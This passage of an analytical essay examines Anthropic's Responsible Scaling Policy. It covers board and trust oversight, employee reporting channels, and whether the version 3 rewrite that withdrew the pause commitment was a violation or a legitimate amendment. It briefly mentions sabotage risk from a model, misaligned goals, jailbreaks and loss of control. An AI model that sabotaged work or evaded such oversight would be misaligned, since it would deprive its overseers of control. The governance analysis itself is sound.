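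The main disagreement is over whether the LTBT would overrule Anthropic's leaders, and experience of ordinary boards does not resolve it. Hatfield-Dodds showed that the LTBT had the power to do so, but Greenblatt wanted evidence that it would use that power. Greenblatt suggested giving the LTBT full-time trustees and a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not fire, and having the chief executive tell staff that he would not fight an attempt by the board to remove him. Hatfield-Dodds left the thread without addressing these suggestions. Greenblatt still considered Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build human-level AI, though he credited its executives for that and did not think it was a high bar.

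Version 3 has since given the LTBT a veto in one situation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), both the board and the LTBT must approve a risk report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

### How a violation could come to light

An employee would probably be the first to notice a breach. In 2024 a reader asked how Anthropic's anonymous reporting line worked, and Hatfield-Dodds went through the steps himself to answer, stopping short of submitting "a nuisance report". He said that in practice he would just raise a concern in a company chat channel, as colleagues sometimes did.

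The formal route began with a two-page policy and a link to a reporting platform run by another company. The link worked from outside Anthropic, so people could report from a personal device or after leaving. They could upload documents, and they received a random password that let them log in later and exchange messages without giving a name. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default. Anyone who did not trust the officer could report to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports.

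She is the chief executive's sister, so the reader wanted another option for complaints about him. Hatfield-Dodds would have been comfortable going to either of them, but he saw why others might not be and said he would suggest adding another board member. He acknowledged that anonymity fails when only one person could have known the facts. He didn't think much could be done about that beyond the company's promise not to retaliate, and he asked for ideas.

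Readers of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a company post shared on LessWrong in 2024, wanted to see the reporting policy. An Anthropic employee, probably Hatfield-Dodds, replied that a published document matters much less than whether the company upholds it, and that preparing one for release takes time and publishing it invites misreadings. The employee added that staff treated reporting as a real option. One reader suggested letting an outside auditor see the policy and publish an opinion on it.

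Anthropic later published the policy anyway. AIWI, which analysed it, notes that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers suspected breaches of the RSP but not every kind of lawbreaking or misconduct. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Under version 3.4, staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board quarterly on all reports, substantiated or not. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Hatfield-Dodds could therefore publicly explain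 a resignation over safety, though his duty of confidentiality might limit the details.

In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible noncompliance. The governance rules in version 3.4 contain no such promise. If an investigation confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public.

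## Version 3 and the difference between changing a policy and violating it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic used its RSP's own amendment procedure to withdraw the policy's central promise, which was to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep acceptably low. Hatfield-Dodds considers this different from breaking the promise, but several LessWrong readers were not persuaded.

### What version 3.0 replaced

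Under version 2, each capability threshold came with safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place before going further. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists can differ greatly. For models that could help a well-resourced team make new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. Meeting its recommendation for the industry would probably require RAND Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers. GovAI also points out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any it already had.

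Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself on. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

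The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Under version 2, a model's safeguards had to meet a set standard, whereas under version 3 Anthropic can report a high risk and still argue for going ahead.

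An appendix about competitors still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs.

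### The case for the change

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

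Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, gave a longer defence on LessWrong in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

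He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had drastic consequences, so staff were under pressure to find that it had not. He expected candid risk reports to be easier to write if an unwelcome conclusion did not automatically trigger a pause.

GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep. It still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

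### The question and Hatfield-Dodds's answer

A reader challenged Hatfield-Dodds in the thread where he had listed some of his conditions for resigning, one of which is a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP. "I'm guessing you don't consider the v3 updates to be willful violation", the reader wrote, adding, "I don't really know why". The reader could see that Anthropic had followed a procedure it had set in advance, but doubted that this could matter much to Hatfield-Dodds if Anthropic was predictably going to change the policy once it became too burdensome.

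The reader also wondered what the RSP condition was for. If version 3 did not violate even the spirit of the policy, the condition seemed to add nothing to Hatfield-Dodds's separate condition about Anthropic being bad for the world. The reader asked for an example of a violation more specific than untrustworthy leaders or bad judgement.

Hatfield-Dodds answered in 2026, after the release of version 3.0. He cited the rule against retaliation as section 4(3), its number before Anthropic inserted another clause above it, most likely on 29 April, so he probably wrote within about two months of the release. His argument that version 3 was not a violation is short:

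1. Updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions".
2. Anthropic updated the policy. (He takes this as given.)
3. Therefore version 3 was not a willful violation.

He made a separate argument that the update was a good one:

1. Following version 2 "would not actually lead to good outcomes".
2. Version 3 is "actually a better safety response to the situation we find ourselves in".
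3. Therefore the update did not make him think that Anthropic was bad for the world, or lose trust in its leaders.

In a footnote, he explained that the situation he meant was that the world had "mostly underperformed my 2023-24 hopes for government action" on catastrophic risks, and that several competing developers had only minimal safety commitments. Karnofsky, by contrast, regarded the disappointing politics as old news and described the revision as mainly a fix for design flaws.

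The argument from the meaning of "violation" would excuse any update, however reckless, as long as Anthropic followed the procedure. Hatfield-Dodds recognized this, writing that an update he thought bad "might well trigger" his conditions about Anthropic's overall effect or its leaders' integrity. His case therefore depends mostly on his claim that version 3 is better, which he supported with little beyond the footnote. He did offer to argue inside the company for good suggestions to improve it. Anthropic clarified two passages in April after readers pointed out problems with them, though its log does not record who passed the comments on.

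### His five examples of a real violation

Hatfield-Dodds gave five examples of willful or serious violations. He correctly cited clauses for three of them, and the other two also correspond to passages in version 3.0. The marginal-risk argument in the first example is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

| Example | Text in version 3.0 | Changes by version 3.4 | Who could detect a breach |
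|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead on a marginal-risk argument without approval from the board and the LTBT | Section 3.4(5) requires both approvals if the argument plays a major role | None | Board members and trustees; outsiders may see the argument but not the vote |
| Breaking the "Anthropic in the lead" promises | Appendix A | A revised definition of "highly capable" | Mainly insiders, since it depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals |
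| Knowingly misleading content in a risk report | Section 3.2 states an intention to be "direct, candid, and informative" | None to this passage | Staff with the full report; outsiders might find an error but could rarely show intent |
| Over-redacting reports for external reviewers | Section 3.6.2 allows redactions only for legal reasons | Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers | The reviewers, who may publish complaints |
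| Retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance | Section 4(3) promises protection | The promise is now in section 4(4) | The employee, who could speak publicly |

These are the kind of examples the reader asked for. One can check, for example, whether the LTBT approved a report without deciding whether Anthropic's leaders have good judgement. But only the "Anthropic in the lead" example directly limits which models the company can build or release. The other four concern approvals, honesty, outside scrutiny and the protection of staff. None of those four would apply if Anthropic published a candid report that a model was dangerous, obtained the necessary approvals and released the model.

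Amendments can also change what counts as a violation in the "in the lead" case. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold that defines a highly capable model. It explained that AI tools might be speeding up research dramatically while other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It would not count that speed-up as crossing the threshold, so the promise to delay would not apply unless its models could also replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

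### The same release under two rules

Suppose a company's policy forbids it from releasing a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job until it has written a case explaining how it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On 1 June it releases such a model without writing the case. If the rule is still in force, the company has violated its policy.

Suppose instead that on 1 May the board had approved a new version without that rule, and the company had published it with a list of changes. If the company then released the same model on 1 June without the written case, it would not be violating its policy.

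Hatfield-Dodds is right that the company has done something different in the second case. The public has had a month's notice, the board has taken responsibility for the change, and anyone can compare the two texts. Employees have had time to object or resign, and legislators have had a chance to respond. A secret breach would have allowed none of this. But in both cases the model is equally dangerous to the people the rule was meant to protect.

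A month is also more notice than the RSP guarantees. Versions 1 and 2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the same day. The public record of changes is more reliable than the advance notice. Besides the changelog, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

The example resembles what happened with the AI R&D-4 threshold. Version 2.2 required a written case of this kind for any model that crossed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. GovAI notes that it also dropped the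 commitment to produce the case.

That was not a breach, because on Anthropic's own assessment the requirement did not yet apply. The loss was smaller than it looks, since Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new risk reports may cover some of the same material. Still, Anthropic removed the requirement just as it was finding it hard to show that the requirement didn't apply.

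### Can a rule constrain a company that can rewrite it?

A rule constrains a company only if it sometimes makes the company do something it would not otherwise do. If Anthropic could amend the RSP instantly and without consequences, the policy would only describe what the company's leaders already wanted.

Amending the policy is slow in practice. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and objected to the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time. The policy can therefore affect decisions when complying is easier than a long internal argument followed by bad publicity. He believed that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about biological weapons as it did. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is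 not a neutral witness, but his claim about how the policy changed the company's behaviour is specific.

The record is worse for the promises that would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests early and narrowed its security standard in the weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. With version 3, it withdrew its promise to pause, at a time when its leaders could foresee having to keep it. According to Karnofsky, the old policy was leading towards a long pause or something close to one.

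Hatfield-Dodds rejected the suggestion that Anthropic acted because the policy had become too costly. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would turn out badly because the company would fall behind its competitors, but falling behind is also what would make a pause so expensive, so an outsider cannot tell which reason motivated its leaders. People make binding promises partly because they do not fully trust their own future judgement, and under the RSP the chief executive is one of the two people who propose any change.

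Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics on this subject, agreed that the old RSP was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. He still thought that Anthropic should be accountable for breaking a promise it should never have made. Hatfield-Dodds's case for version 3 therefore cannot settle the matter, because a company can be right to change course and still owe something to the people who relied on its promise.

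Anthropic could still choose to pause after withdrawing the promise. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), the chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic is willing. But the RSP no longer requires it to withhold models, except in the cases in the appendix on competitors, so its leaders can generally end a pause whenever they think best.

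### Were readers misled?

Another reader pressed Hatfield-Dodds on the other half of his condition, which covers "misleading the public" about the RSP. This reader guessed that most people had understood the promise about dangerous models to mean "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this… unless we publicly change our mind first". The reader argued that Anthropic had either let a large part of the public be misled, if that understanding was wrong, or broken an implied promise to keep the commitment permanently, if it was right. The reader admitted that good data on what people had believed would be hard to find.

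The revision clauses are evidence against reading the RSP as a permanent promise. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes them from both earlier versions, and each allows changes with the board's approval after consultation with the LTBT. But in version 1, Anthropic also said it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying the tests. It could envisage a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but would do this only in consultation with governments.

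Version 3 was a comprehensive rewrite, and Anthropic did not cite an emergency of that kind to justify it. Anyone who relied on the 2023 text had reason to be surprised. Karnofsky disagreed that the change was inconsistent with the original project. He said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed to limit changes to its details.

Readers of version 2 had more warning. The revision clause no longer described most updates as incremental, and a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. GovAI concluded that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle. Instead of using the exception, Anthropic rewrote the policy before the situation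 it feared had arisen.

Statements by Anthropic and its staff about the policy are harder to defend. The 2023 announcement that Hatfield-Dodds posted on LessWrong said the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety work fell behind. Well before version 3, a commenter said this might be technically true but was misleading in practice, because Anthropic had to pause only until it changed the policy. The commenter did not expect it to pause long enough to put sufficient safeguards in place, and thought that continuing might even be for the best. But the commenter wanted the company to say so, and its leaders to tell employees how likely they were to abandon the commitments to stay competitive.

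Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The conversations were private, and Habryka's account does not identify Hatfield-Dodds as one of the speakers. Some public evidence supports the account. Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pause were "very clear". He later explained that he had been describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them.

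Karnofsky had seen few specific examples of people making or relying on promises, and could not recall coming across any himself. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment. GovAI likewise found that Anthropic had given the impression that its pause commitment was binding and had failed to correct it.

The reader's dilemma omits the possibility that people misread the policy, which had a revision clause from the start. That might excuse Anthropic if only careless readers had misunderstood, but the excuse is weaker because some of the company's own staff encouraged the stronger reading. The evidence therefore gives more support to the charge that Anthropic misled the public than to the charge that it broke a promise never to revise the policy. It does not show that Anthropic's leaders meant to mislead anyone.

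Hatfield-Dodds is not known to have replied to this reader. He could deny that Anthropic misled the public, or accept that it did but argue that his condition covers only severe or willful cases.
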